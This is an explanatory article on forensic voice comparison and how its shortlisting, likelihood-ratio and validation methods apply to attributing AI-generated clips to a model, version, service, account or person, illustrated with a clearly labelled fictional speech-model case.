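# Attributing AI-generated content and misuse by shortlisting and verification, on the model of forensic voice comparison

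## How voice examiners search for a speaker and test a match

Forensic voice comparison is the examination of recorded speech to help a court decide who was speaking. The examiner usually has one recording of an unknown speaker (a threatening phone call, say) and one of a known speaker, and assesses how similar the two voices are and how strongly the similarity suggests that they belong to the same person. Investigators of AI-generated content face a similar problem. They have a recording, image or text of unknown origin that could have come from any of many generators (AI models and services), each with many user accounts. Voice examiners have worked on their version of the problem for about sixty years and have made instructive mistakes.

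Identification compares one unknown sample with many candidates to find the closest. Verification tests whether an unknown sample and one named candidate share a source. Engineers write identification as 1:N and verification as 1:1. The terms vary across fields. Psychologists, for instance, say "speaker identification" when a listener judges a single pair of recordings.

Police run identifications to get a list of best matches, but much casework starts with a suspect and involves no search. A common short description of police practice leaves out these cases. In that description, examiners first search for the best matches, then run verifications on the names in the list until they reach a "conclusive match", and the prosecution and defence argue over the result. Forensic statisticians have spent decades telling examiners not to report this kind of finding, but many still do.

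### Searching for a suspect, comparing for a court

Aalto University's *Forensic Speaker Recognition*, a chapter in an online textbook, uses a burglary to distinguish the investigative stage from the evaluative stage. The investigative stage produces a lead. The police run a fingermark the thief left through a database, get back a ranked list of similar prints, check the people on the list for alibis and criminal records, and arrest someone. The evaluative stage begins when there is a suspect and a trial. A forensic practitioner compares the mark from the house with the suspect's print and reports to the judge or jury, who also have the rest of the evidence.

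Examiners compare voices in the same two stages. In the investigative stage, software scores the unknown voice against a stored collection and ranks the candidates. Many police forces have such systems, according to Aalto University, but they are less popular than fingerprint searches because voices are much less useful than fingerprints for telling people apart under forensic conditions.

Verification also works differently in court than in a bank. A bank that checks callers by voice sets a threshold and accepts everyone who scores above it, knowing that some decisions will be wrong. The bank is entitled to decide who is speaking, but in court that decision belongs to the judge or jury, not the examiner. Aalto University therefore considers threshold verification unsuited to forensic use. Examiners also have worse recordings to work with. Bank customers enrol willingly and can call back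 from a quiet room, whereas the speaker on a covert recording may not know that a microphone is there.

*Statistical Models in Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2020) lists common scenarios in which the questioned recording is a call to a call centre, an intercepted call or a covert recording, and the known recording is a police interview with a suspect or a call made from custody. Somebody has already picked the suspect, often for reasons unconnected with the voice. A match found by searching does not carry the same weight as a match with someone suspected on other grounds, but it is hard to say how often suspects are found by searching a database. *International Practices in Forensic Speaker Comparisons* (Gold and French, 2019) reports a survey of 39 laboratories and practitioners in 23 countries. Its 62 questions were grouped under six headings, none of which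 was how the police had found the suspect.

The Speaker Identification Integrated Project (SIIP) is an example of a speaker search that police forces set out to build. It ran from 2014 to 2018 with European Union funding and had 19 partners from policing, industry and universities, according to INTERPOL's *Speaker Identification Integrated Project (SIIP)*. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, explains the motive. People under surveillance swap prepaid phones and online identities, and in an estimated 30% of transcripts from lawful interception, the police do not know who the second party to the call is.

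SIIP enrolled good-quality voice samples from known people in a reference database, which the project called the "blacklist", and compared each intercepted voice with every entry. Another mode collected files from social media and compared them all with the same database; by the project's figures, a typical job compared about a million files with a thousand voices. The software combined the results of several engines, which compared voices, estimated gender, age, language and accent, and spotted keywords.

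CORDIS reports "much higher true-positive identification" from the fused system than from any engine alone, and adds that police used the system on real cases during the last field test, in Lyon in November 2017. This comparison with the system's own engines doesn't measure how often it put the wrong person on the list, which an investigator would also want to know. The project team considered the technology ready to deploy across Europe, but judged uptake of the integrated system "unlikely in the short term".

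### Similarity divided by typicality

If the search, or ordinary police work, produces a suspect who sounds very like the caller, the strength of that evidence depends on how many other people sound like the caller. For example, a match between two men's voices at an average pitch of 70 Hz counts for more than an equally close match at about 120 Hz, because the lower pitch is rare and the higher one is common among men.

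The likelihood ratio puts this into a number. It is the probability of the evidence if one proposition is true, divided by its probability if the competing proposition is true:

LR = p(E | same speaker) / p(E | different speakers)

The top of the fraction measures similarity, and the bottom measures typicality. Examiners assess typicality against a relevant population, meaning the other people who could be the speaker in the recording if the suspect is not.

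In *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*, Morrison and Enzinger (2019) work through a deliberately simple case with simulated data. The unknown speaker's average pitch is 99 Hz. They sort 100 recordings of the known speaker and recordings of 1,000 other men by pitch into bands 10 Hz wide. For the band from 90 to 100 Hz, the histogram value is 0.0360 for the known speaker and 0.0066 for the population. The likelihood ratio is 0.0360/0.0066 = 5.45, so the measured pitch is about five and a half times as probable if the recording is of the known speaker as if it is of some other man.

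The likelihood ratio depends on the model. With bands 5 Hz wide, the same data give 3.57. With bands 1 Hz wide they give 3.00, though bands that narrow hold too few recordings for a good estimate. Replacing the histograms with smooth bell curves gives 3.12. The choice of population changes the ratio more. With the same suspect and the same call, if the other men's average pitch were 10 Hz higher, 99 Hz would be more unusual among them and the ratio would rise to 6.68. If it were 10 Hz lower, the ratio would drop to 1.88. A likelihood ratio is relative to a particular population, so readers can't interpret it unless the examiner states which population was used.

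What should a court do with a likelihood ratio of 5? Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, says to multiply:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Morrison and Enzinger imagine a crime on an island of 101 people where, before any evidence, the defendant is no more likely than anyone else to be the speaker. The prior odds are therefore 1 to 100. A likelihood ratio of 5 makes them 5 to 100, or 1 to 20, so the speaker is still far more likely to be someone else. If the court already knows that the speaker is male, and half of the other islanders are men, the odds start at 1 to 50 and end at 1 to 10. The final odds differ because of what the court already knew, since the voice evidence is the same in both cases.

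This is the main reason why examiners who use likelihood ratios report only the strength of the evidence. To say "it is probably him", an examiner needs prior odds, which depend on evidence that the examiner should not weigh and may be better off not knowing. Saying "it is him" is worse because, as Morrison and Enzinger point out, an examiner who declares an identification is claiming to be infallible, and implicitly claiming that no alibi or other evidence could count against the voice.

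Even specialists can easily get this logic wrong. OSAC's *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024), a proposed standard from the committees that develop forensic standards in the United States, repeats an example from a textbook in which 80% of the pairs with a certain high similarity come from the same speaker and 10% come from different speakers, giving a likelihood ratio of 80/10 = 8. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because the two shares should add up to 100%. The example works only if 80% of same-speaker pairs and 10% of different-speaker pairs are this similar. The classic error in this field, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, is to confuse the probability of the evidence given the proposition with the probability of the proposition given the evidence.

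### What examiners report in practice

Examiners state conclusions in several other ways, and two surveys show how much practice varies. INTERPOL surveyed police agencies in its member countries in 2016, and Morrison and Enzinger report the answers of the 44 that had speaker recognition capabilities. Gold and French collected data mostly through professional networks of forensic speech scientists, finishing in 2017, and 38 respondents described how they reported their conclusions. Some respondents in each survey named more than one method.

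| Way of reporting | Police agencies, 2016 (of 44) | Laboratories and practitioners, 2017 (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical: same speaker or different speakers (police agencies could also answer "inconclusive") | 22 | 2 |
| Probability that the speakers are the same, in numbers | 3 | 9 (numbers and words together) |
| The same, in words | 4 | counted above |
| UK Position Statement | 3 | 5 |
| Support statement | not listed | 9 |
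| Likelihood ratio in words | 9 | 10 |
| Likelihood ratio in numbers | 10 | 5 |

The common description, in which examiners report a "conclusive match", is fairly accurate for half the police agencies but not for the specialists Gold and French surveyed. Specialists are moving toward likelihood ratios. In Gold and French's earlier survey, published in 2011, about 20% used them in words or numbers, compared with roughly 40% in 2017. Over the same period, the share using statements such as "it is very likely the same speaker" fell from 40% to 24%.

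Under the 2007 UK Position Statement, the examiner first decided whether the two samples were consistent with one speaker and then judged how distinctive their shared features were. These judgments resemble those of similarity and typicality, but the examiner made them on different scales and had no rule for combining them. British practitioners have since replaced this method with support statements, which express in a phrase how strongly the evidence supports one proposition over the other. OSAC describes these statements as a simplified form of the likelihood ratio for judges and juries, and says they were the preferred British method as of 2022.

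Some of the resistance to categorical findings comes from the history of voiceprinting, in which examiners matched speakers by comparing spectrograms (pictures of sound energy by time and frequency). In 1962 an article in *Nature* reported that people with no training in phonetics could do this with 99% accuracy. According to OSAC, the examiners were high-school students with a week's instruction. Prosecutors took the method to court. A more careful study ten years later found 6% false identifications and 13% false eliminations in the laboratory, and in 1979 the US National Research Council concluded that errors rose as test conditions came closer to real ones. OSAC calls voiceprinting discredited, though 21 agencies in the INTERPOL survey still used spectrograms in some form. In SIIP, "voiceprints" meant stored computer models of voices, not spectrograms.

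### From a recording to a likelihood ratio

In Gold and French's second survey, 41% of respondents used automatic speaker recognition, up from 17% in the first, and all who used it combined it with human analysis. *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System* (Weber, Enzinger and colleagues, 2022) documents one such system in enough detail to follow it from end to end.

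A person or a program first removes the silences and other people's speech from the recording. The system then slides a 25-millisecond window across the remaining speech in 10-millisecond steps, measuring the energy in 40 frequency bands at each step. A minute of speech becomes about 6,000 rows of 40 numbers.

A neural network turns those rows into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the voice. This system's embedding, a type called an x-vector, has 512 numbers however long the recording is. The developers trained the network on about a million recordings of some 6,000 people to identify which of them was speaking. People in a criminal case are unlikely to be among those 6,000, so the developers discard the network's final answer and keep the layer just before it. In that layer, recordings of one person tend to land close together and recordings of different people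 further apart, even for people who weren't in the training data.

A statistical step then reduces the 512 numbers to 120, keeping the directions in which speakers differ and suppressing those in which telephones and rooms differ. The data used to train this step should resemble the recordings in the case, including any mismatch between a noisy phone call and an interview room. Where such recordings are scarce, the system adjusts a large set of unrelated recordings to make them more like those in the case.

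A second model then compares the two reduced embeddings and returns a score, which is higher when the voices are more likely to belong to one person. The score already accounts for typicality as well as similarity, but its size has no meaning on its own. One system's scores might run from 0 to 1 and another's from 5,000 to a million, as Aalto University remarks, and both could rank pairs of voices equally well. Ranking is good enough for an investigative shortlist, but a raw score is useless to a court because nobody can say how much a score of 5,300 should change the odds.

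Calibration converts the system's scores into likelihood ratios. The examiner runs the system on many pairs of recordings, some known to come from one speaker and others from two, made under conditions like those of the case. A logistic regression fitted to the results then does the conversion, essentially by shifting and stretching the scale of the scores. In a well-calibrated system, a reported likelihood ratio of 10 turns up ten times as often among same-speaker pairs as among different-speaker pairs, at least for voices and recordings like those in the calibration set.

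### Counting the errors

Any system that accepts or rejects candidates at a threshold can accept a wrong candidate or reject a right one, which is called a miss. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong candidates it accepts, and the true-positive rate is the share of right candidates it accepts. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so neither is very informative without the other.

In a search, even a tiny false-positive rate can overwhelm the user. A typical SIIP job compares a million files against a thousand voices, which makes a billion comparisons. If one wrong pair in 100,000 passed the threshold, the system would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

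To compare systems, researchers often combine the two rates into one figure, the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and miss rates are equal. In one study of British voices, an x-vector system had an equal error rate of 4%, while individual listeners ranged from 13% to 67%. But researchers find that threshold after the test, using the correct answers. Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) object in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* that the measure therefore hides bias, because a system whose actual threshold is badly placed can reject far too many true matches and still have a good equal error rate. The measure also gives equal weight to low-confidence and high-confidence mistakes.

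The log-likelihood-ratio cost, written Cllr, deals with that by penalizing each answer according to how misleading it is. For a pair of different speakers with likelihood ratio LR, the penalty is log₂(1 + LR). For a same-speaker pair, it is log₂(1 + 1/LR). Cllr is the mean of the average penalties for the two kinds of pair. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 for two different people gets a penalty of about 1.07, while a ratio of 1,000 for the same two people gets almost 10. Lower values of Cllr are better. A system that always answers 1 gives no information and has a Cllr of exactly 1, so a system with a Cllr above 1 is on average worse than one that gives no information.

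### Tests under the conditions of the case

A Cllr measured on clean studio speech is a poor guide to performance on a shouted call from a moving car. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021) set out what an examiner should do about this in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*. Its 13 authors include staff of the German and Dutch national forensic laboratories, and it has seven further supporters.

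It mainly requires that the examiner test the system under the conditions of the case. In every test pair, one recording should resemble the questioned recording and the other should resemble the known one in noise, transmission, length and so on. The speakers should represent the relevant population, and the system should not have been trained on recordings of any of them. If the examiner cannot find or make suitable test data, or if the results are badly calibrated, the examiner should not compare the case recordings.

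The consensus sets a lenient standard for performance, since the only pass mark it accepts as logically justified is a Cllr below 1. A weak but well-calibrated system gives likelihood ratios close to 1, and a court can combine such small contributions with its other evidence. The concern is overstatement. If the tests produced likelihood ratios between 1/1,000 and 100 and the case comparison gives 10,000, the examiner should suspect a mistake, perhaps a population that does not include the caller. Whether the test data resemble the case closely enough remains a subjective judgement, and the examiner should tell the court so.

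Practice lagged well behind this in 2017. Of the 14 users of automatic systems who answered Gold and French's question about testing, five always tested the system under relevant conditions, three sometimes did and six did not. Six of the 14 did not calibrate. Those answers predate the consensus, so practice may have improved since, but the consensus recommendations are not binding.

Morrison and colleagues also put investigative applications outside their scope. Their rules therefore cover the second stage of the procedure, the comparison that goes to court, but not how well the search that produced the suspect has to work.

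ISO 21043, an international standard for forensic science, partly fills that gap. Its parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting came out in 2025. It gives forensic disciplines a common vocabulary and sets requirements for every stage from recovering an item to reporting on it. Its part on interpretation covers both investigative and evaluative questions, and bases evaluation on the likelihood ratio. Because the standard is general, it does not specify which recordings a voice examiner should test on, and the consensus remains the more useful document for that.

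### Listeners against an automatic system

Judges sometimes ask why they should not listen to the recordings themselves. Basu and colleagues tested this approach with recordings that imitated those in a real Australian case: a landline call with babble in the background, and an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. They made 61 pairs, 31 with the same speaker in both recordings and 30 with different speakers, and cut each recording to about 15 seconds.

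The listeners were volunteers with university degrees, recruited online and paid £21. After exclusions, there were 53 from Australia, 61 from North America and 55 Spanish speakers. For each pair, they estimated how many times more likely the voices' properties were if one man had spoken than if two had, or the reverse. The automatic system, a version of one described by Weber and colleagues, calculated likelihood ratios for the same pairs.

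The system's Cllr was 0.42, and the best listener's was 0.51. Of the 169 listeners, 104 scored 1 or worse, including 30 of the 53 Australians, who were hearing their own accent. Over 90% leaned more toward "different speakers" than the system did, perhaps because the mismatched recordings made the same man sound like two different people. The researchers then gave the system's likelihood ratios to a new group of North Americans (57 in the paper's results, 55 in its discussion), who could also listen to the recordings. This group did much better than the unaided listeners, but its best member scored 0.43, slightly worse than the system alone, and the top scorers were those who stayed closest to the system's likelihood ratios.

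Paid volunteers at home probably try less hard than a judge would, so the best listener is a more informative comparison than the average one. The system was calibrated for these recording conditions and the listeners had no such help, so their Cllr scores are worse partly because they didn't know how to turn an impression into a number. Basu and colleagues reply that judges get no calibration either. That is reasonable for their question, but it means the study doesn't cleanly compare human listening with algorithms. Several of the researchers also develop the system they tested. The listeners were laypeople, and in two earlier studies that the paper cites, trained phoneticians equalled or beat the automatic systems of the day.

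It is still fairly safe to conclude that a judge should not rely on unaided listening, but not that a match can be "conclusive." The system's Cllr was 0.21 on the full-length recordings and doubled when they were cut to 15 seconds. The system was the most accurate method in the experiment, but when Basu and colleagues forced it to choose between "same" and "different" on the short recordings, it was right only 87% of the time.

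## Deciding what is to be attributed, and against which alternatives

A forensic voice examiner almost always asks whether the same person spoke in both recordings. An investigator with an AI-generated clip first has to decide whether to identify a kind of model, a particular release, a company's website, a user account or a person, because evidence that settles one of these questions can be worthless for another.

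### Six things to attribute

Suppose a town councillor receives a 30-second message in which a synthetic voice threatens her children. Investigators suspect that it was generated by Corvid 2.1, a release in a fictional family of speech models. The developer runs the model on a website, where a Mr Hale holds account 4417. The investigators could try to establish any of six claims, each of which needs its own pair of propositions. Each pair after the first assumes that the claim in the row above is true.

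| What is attributed | Proposition | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | A Corvid model made the clip | A model from another family made it |
| Exact version | Corvid 2.1 made the clip | Another Corvid model made it, such as 2.0 or somebody's modified copy |
| Hosted service | Someone made the clip with Corvid 2.1 on the developer's website | Someone made it with Corvid 2.1 running elsewhere |
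| Account | Someone made the clip through account 4417 | Someone made it through another account on the website |
| Person | Mr Hale made the clip through account 4417 | Someone else made it through account 4417 |
| Intent | Mr Hale made the clip to frighten the councillor | Mr Hale made it for another purpose, such as a radio play |

Forensic scientists sort propositions in a similar way, into a "hierarchy of propositions". The University of Dundee's *Hierarchy of propositions* gives examples. At the source level, the blood on the defendant's shoes came from the claimant, or it came from someone else. At the activity level, the defendant kicked the claimant, or was not there when the claimant was kicked. At the offence level, the defendant assaulted the claimant, or did not. Even if the blood is almost certainly the claimant's, it may still be unclear how it got onto the shoes.

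*A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* (2022) describes a stolen car that crashed into a group of pedestrians. Two men admitted being in the car, and each said the other was driving. Showing that both had left DNA somewhere in the car would have added nothing, but DNA on the two airbags could help to show who sat where. Similarly, if two flatmates share account 4417, proof that the clip came from the account would not show which of them made it. The paper also points out that biological results carry no information about intent. The sound of a clip carries little, since a threat performed for a radio play can sound the same as a real one.

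The distinction between version and service is less obvious. If the developer's website and a hobbyist's laptop run identical copies of Corvid 2.1 at the same settings, the clip's acoustic properties are equally probable under both propositions. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, however good the analysis. Only something that differs between the two places can help, such as a watermark that the website adds or the website's own logs. Even the logs do not establish which person generated the clip. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence about images and video, notes that people share accounts or lose control of them, and that whoever published a file may not be whoever generated it.

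Evidence can also come from higher up. If the provider has kept an exact copy of the clip under account 4417, that settles the version and the service as well. A case that has to climb one step at a time is weaker than it looks, because the doubts accumulate. Brümmer and de Villiers (2014), in *What is the 'relevant population' in Bayesian forensic inference?*, work this out for a voice case with three linked questions, all of which must go against the suspect. With O₁, O₂ and O₃ as the odds against each answer, the odds against the whole are

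O = (1 + O₁)(1 + O₂)(1 + O₃) − 1

which is close to the sum of the three when all are small. The same arithmetic works for the clip. Take the family as certain and put the odds at 1 to 20 against each of the next four steps, from version to person. Every step is then about 95% sure, but the probability that Mr Hale made the clip is only about 82%.

A cautious investigator might therefore report only the lowest claim, the one about the model. *Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities* objects to treating this kind of caution as safe. Such caution protects the scientist but gives the court no guidance on the question it has to decide, and a court that mistakes the finding about the model for an answer to that question may convict the wrong person. A report that names Corvid 2.1 should at least add that the finding does not distinguish Mr Hale from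 any other user of the model.

### How a generator differs from a voice

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a person's recorded voice changes with health, mood, age and microphone, that speakers can disguise their voices, and that different people's voices overlap. But a voice belongs to one body, whereas a model is a file of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly. When a developer publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own machines and leave nothing in any provider's records. Even a model that runs only on its developer's website may have millions of users, so identifying the model does far less to identify a person than recognising a voice does.

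People also modify the file. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, produces a model that is only partly a new source. *CSF* (2026) prompted 13 fine-tuned image models and compared their output with that of possible parent models. For each one, the correct parent family came out ahead of all the others combined. The method also worked on distilled models, or "students", which developers train to imitate the output of another model, the "teacher". Such inherited traits help identify the family but make the version harder to identify, since a clip with the teacher's traits may have come from the student. The researchers could also prompt the suspect model itself, which the investigators of the councillor's message cannot do. Jia and colleagues warn that merging, distillation and fine-tuning all make a model's ancestry harder to recover.

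Ordinary updates cause a milder form of the same problem. New versions of image models often inherit statistical traits and style from their predecessors, according to *IncreFA* (2026). *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reconstructs family relationships between models from their output images alone. A provider can also replace a version overnight without changing the product's name. Police can usually still record a suspect whose voice has aged, but if Corvid 2.1 is no longer on the website and its weights were never public, investigators need old samples of its output or the provider's help.

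While the model is available, though, investigators have an advantage over voice examiners, who must work from a single interview, whatever the suspect's mood and the room. Investigators can have Corvid 2.1 and its rivals speak the exact words of the threat a thousand times each, vary the settings, and send every result through the messaging app that carried the original. This comes close to the matched test data that is called for in the consensus on voice validation and that examiners struggle to find. It isn't always possible, since a provider's safety filter may block the threat, and Jia and colleagues observe that a newsroom may be unable to run a test that needs private weights or thousands of paid queries.

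### Any other generator, or a sibling

Some invented figures show how much the choice of alternative can change the answer. Suppose the councillor's message has an acoustic trace that appears in 90% of clips from Corvid 2.1, 85% of clips from Corvid 2.0, and 1% of clips from any generator outside the Corvid family.

| If Corvid 2.1 did not make the clip, the source was | Probability of the trace | Likelihood ratio for Corvid 2.1 |
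|---|---|---|
| A generator outside the family | 0.01 | 90 |
| One of 100 equally likely generators, including Corvid 2.0 | 0.018 | 49 |
| Corvid 2.0 with probability 10%, otherwise an outsider | 0.094 | 9.6 |
| Corvid 2.0 with probability 50%, otherwise an outsider | 0.43 | 2.1 |
| Corvid 2.0 | 0.85 | 1.06 |

The clip and the analysis are the same in every row. Real sibling models can be as similar as these. *The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification in Synthetic Speech Source Tracing* (Firc, Lička and colleagues, 2026) reports pairs of speech models that a classifier could tell apart no better than by guessing, although its error rate was 2% or less on some less closely related pairs.

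The middle rows differ only in how much weight the sibling gets. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) stresses that equal weights are a special case and that each decision-maker may use different weights. Any source with a prior probability above zero belongs in the population. If a benchmark tests a hundred generators equally often, it gives them equal weight by default, though a few popular services presumably make most of the clips in circulation.

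Other candidates can be ruled out for reasons unrelated to the trace. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* recounts a doping case in which the DNA in a urine sample was not the athlete's but resembled it. The results were about a billion times more probable if the urine came from her sister than if it came from an unrelated person, and the scientist reported a 99.9999999% probability that it was the sister's. The athlete's lawyer replied that the athlete had no sister (she did have a half-sister). Similarly, a model that did not exist when the councillor received the message cannot have written it, however closely the text resembles the model's output.

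*DNA* (2026), a method for attributing images, handles the easy and hard comparisons in separate stages. It first looks for the model family and stops if none fits. Otherwise it picks a version from within the family. The second stage is closed-set, meaning that it assumes the true version is on the list. If investigators used the same design for speech, a private fine-tune of Corvid could be correctly assigned to the Corvid family and then wrongly attributed to another version in that family.

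### Who chooses the relevant population

In principle, the defence's account of events determines the relevant population. Hughes and Foulkes (2017), in *What is the relevant population?*, say that if the defendant claims his brother made the call, the relevant population is the brother. In practice, the examiner has to supply a defence proposition, because the defence rarely offers a usable one in time. Hughes and Rhodes (2018), in *Questions, propositions and assessing different levels of evidence*, report that in their British casework a well-formed defence proposition arrives in fewer than 5% of criminal cases, usually long after the examiner has written the report.

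Narrowing the comparison population can improve results if the population is the right one. Hughes and Foulkes compared 40 young men with standard southern British accents, using the vowel in "hi" and "bye". When they measured typicality against other southern speakers, the evidence that recordings of two different men came from different speakers was on average about 10,000 times stronger than when they used a mixture of British accents. Cllr, which measures error in likelihood ratios, was also lower, at 0.325 rather than 0.396. But in their earlier work, the wrong narrow population did considerably worse than a broad one. Investigators who compare the clip only with other Corvid models could likewise get worse results than with a broader comparison if the clip came from a different family.

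Voice examiners have argued about whether they may narrow the population using what they hear. Hicks and colleagues argued in 2015 that they generally should not, comparing it to a shoe print expert who asks only whether this Nike Air Max or another one left a print, and so loses the value of knowing that it was an Air Max. Morrison, Enzinger and Zhang (2016), in *Refining the relevant population in forensic voice comparison*, replied that this misunderstood voice casework, where an examiner with too broad a population cannot sample it properly. In a later letter, *Reply to Hicks et alii (2017) Reply to Morrison et alii (2016)* (2017), they found most of the disagreement resolved. If a speaker's sex, language and accent are obvious to everyone and undisputed, the examiner can use them to define the population and tell the court so.

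Hughes and Rhodes doubt that accents are so obvious. Laypeople are bad at identifying them, and many of those who act on a report never hear the recording. Hughes and Rhodes would count the accent as evidence. If 2% of people in the UK have it and the suspect is one of them, that alone gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.02 = 50.

This dispute seems easier to settle for generators. We cannot expect jurors to tell by listening which family of models produced a clip, so the model family fails the test that Morrison, Enzinger and Zhang set for narrowing the population. Investigators should instead present the family as a finding, with its own likelihood ratio. They can still narrow the population by facts that nobody contests, such as the language of the clip and the date it arrived.

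Hughes and Rhodes prefer to give courts a single combined conclusion, because people struggle to interpret even one likelihood ratio. But one of their own examples suggests caution. A man with a London accent commits an assault in a Highland village, and the suspect has the same accent, which is rare there. The finer details of the two voices are moderately strong evidence that they belong to different men. The product of the two results may still favour the same man. In the same way, a strong match to the Corvid family could hide moderate evidence against version 2.1. Reporting two separate figures seems better here, since searching the website's logs for 2.1 is of little use if the version is wrong.

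Brümmer and de Villiers think that using the same background assumptions in both halves of the ratio matters more than who chooses them. Investigators would break this rule if they sent Corvid's samples through the messaging app but tested its rivals on clean audio. The choice of alternative also depends on who is answering the accusation, because the developer and Mr Hale would be replying to different claims. The developer may say that somebody ran a copy elsewhere, while Mr Hale may say that somebody else used his login.

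Hughes and Rhodes suggest using census data when a hoax caller in Manchester has an Australian accent, but there is no census of generators. In *DeepfakeGenome*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 methods of forging faces, compared with 3 to 28 in each of the 12 earlier collections they list. But 41 of the 100 are generative adversarial networks, an older type of model, and only 13 are closed-source. Most research on attributing text also starts from a predefined list of models, according to *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026).

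Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes*, consider it unrealistic to assume access to every possible speech generator. Their system compares two clips and scores whether the same generator made both, so it does not need training on every candidate. Investigators still need a relevant population of generators to interpret the score. Some of those generators will be private copies that nobody has listed, and investigators can only guess how these behave from the models they have.

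## Producing a shortlist of generators

A search can return only generators that somebody has sampled. The search is closed-set if investigators assume that the true source is among them, and open-set if the source may be missing. An open-set search needs one more possible answer, "none of these". Almost every real case is open-set, if only because the source could be a private copy of a generator, but many of the highest accuracy figures come from closed-set tests.

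### From samples to a ranked list

The investigators of the councillor's message first need samples from each candidate generator. For speech, they can start with the Multi-Language Audio Anti-Spoofing Dataset (MLAAD). Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2024) introduced the dataset and have expanded it since. For each pairing of a speech model with a language, they pick 1,000 random passages from recordings of audiobooks, speeches and interviews, translate the text if necessary, and have the model read it aloud. The September 2026 release covers 205 models and 54 languages and contains about 1,150 hours of audio. The models come from Coqui.ai and Hugging Face, where developers publish models for others to download, so the dataset probably lacks services that run only on their owners' websites. Investigators would have to generate those samples themselves.

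Investigators then train a neural network on the samples. A plain classifier has one output for each candidate, so it must be retrained whenever a generator is added. Negroni and colleagues consider this impractical because new generators appear so quickly. The alternative is to train the network to produce embeddings, like x-vectors for voices, but with clips from the same generator placed close together whoever seems to be speaking. *Open-Set Source Tracing as Compositional Factors via Structured Prototypes* (Rubio, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the speaker, who is the target in speaker recognition, is a nuisance here. To add a generator, investigators average the embeddings of a few of its clips and store the result as a reference point.

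The network also turns the questioned clip into an embedding, and the software measures how closely its direction matches that of each reference point, using cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose the threat scores 0.81 against Corvid 2.1, 0.79 against Corvid 2.0 and 0.44 against Heron, a fictional rival. Sorting the scores gives the ranking. If the investigators had set the threshold for a known source at 0.70, both Corvids would pass. For a clip whose best score was 0.55, the result would be "none of these".

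Investigators can't set that bar from the listed generators alone. They also need clips from generators they have deliberately left off the list, to see how high those clips can score. The rule for combining scores matters too. In *Open-Set Source Tracing of Audio Deepfake Systems*, Klein, Tak and Khoury (2025) tried several rules on one network, each time with a threshold that accepted 95% of clips from known systems. With a popular rule at its usual setting, the network also accepted 92% of clips from unseen systems. That rule added up the scores for all the candidates, and clips from unseen systems often moderately resembled many of them. A rule that gave more weight to the best candidate cut the figure to 11%.

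### How many candidates to keep

Recall at k is the share of test clips whose true generator is among the top k candidates. *Audio Deepfake Source Tracing using Multi-Attribute Open-Set Identification and Verification* (Falez, Marteau and colleagues, 2025) reports it for k = 1 and k = 3, with five reference clips for each generator. On a test set with 110 generators, the best network ranked the true generator first for 48% of clips and in the top three for 75%. On a part of MLAAD with 41 generators, the best figures were 85% and 97%.

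A shortlist needs high recall more than high precision (the share of listed names that are right), because a second step will test every name on it. One example uses 100 clips, the recall figures for 110 generators, and invented accuracy rates for the one-to-one test, which accepts the right generator 90% of the time and a wrong one 1% of the time.

| Candidates kept per clip | Clips with the true source on the list | Precision of the lists | True sources accepted | Wrong sources accepted |
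|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48% | 43 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 75 | 25% | 68 | 2 |
| All 110 | 100 | 0.9% | 90 | 109 |

Keeping three names instead of one roughly halves the precision, but the investigators find about 24 more true sources and accept only about two more wrong ones. No later test can recover a source that the search left out. If they kept all 110 names, however, wrong acceptances would outnumber right ones, and a longer search also changes how strong a match is as evidence. The invented 1% rate of wrong acceptances is also optimistic, because the wrong names on a shortlist are the generators most like the true source and so the hardest to rule out.

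A sensible way to choose k, the number of names on the shortlist, is to run the search on clips of known origin, processed like the clip in the case, and stop where extra names add little recall. It also seems wise to keep closely related generators together on the list. Klein and colleagues found that their 2025 network confused the speech model Bark with its smaller version about 40% of the time in each direction, while the next most common confusion occurred 3% of the time. A list of two names would have included the true source in most of those cases.

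### When the source is on the list

Early researchers attributing synthetic speech mostly built closed-set classifiers, and some researchers still do. In *Explainability by Design*, Pham, Chhibber and Kinnunen (2026) reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each system) of 99.64% on 17 systems from ASVspoof 2019, a collection made for a contest in detecting fake speech. Speech generators have changed a great deal since 2019.

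Such a figure doesn't show what the network has learned to recognise. Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026), in *Understanding the strengths and weaknesses of SSL models*, tried to find out by holding almost everything else constant. They trained four well-known speech architectures on the same 24 hours of one woman reading, and saved nine versions of each at different points in training. Adding the developers' own release of each model gave them 40 sources.

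The system identified the architecture almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.98. For the exact version, the score was about 0.5. Guessing would have given 0.025, so the versions leave distinct traces, but not enough to rely on. This was a hard test, because snapshots from a single training run are probably more alike than Corvid 2.0 and 2.1 would be.

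Networks can also do well by recognising voices instead of generators. Firc and colleagues cite an experiment in which the F1 score for source tracing fell from about 0.99 to 0.74 once all the clips had the same speaker. If most of the Corvid samples are in one voice, a network may rank Corvid first for a clip in that voice from another generator. Investigators can reduce this risk by producing samples from every candidate in the same set of voices, where the generators allow it.

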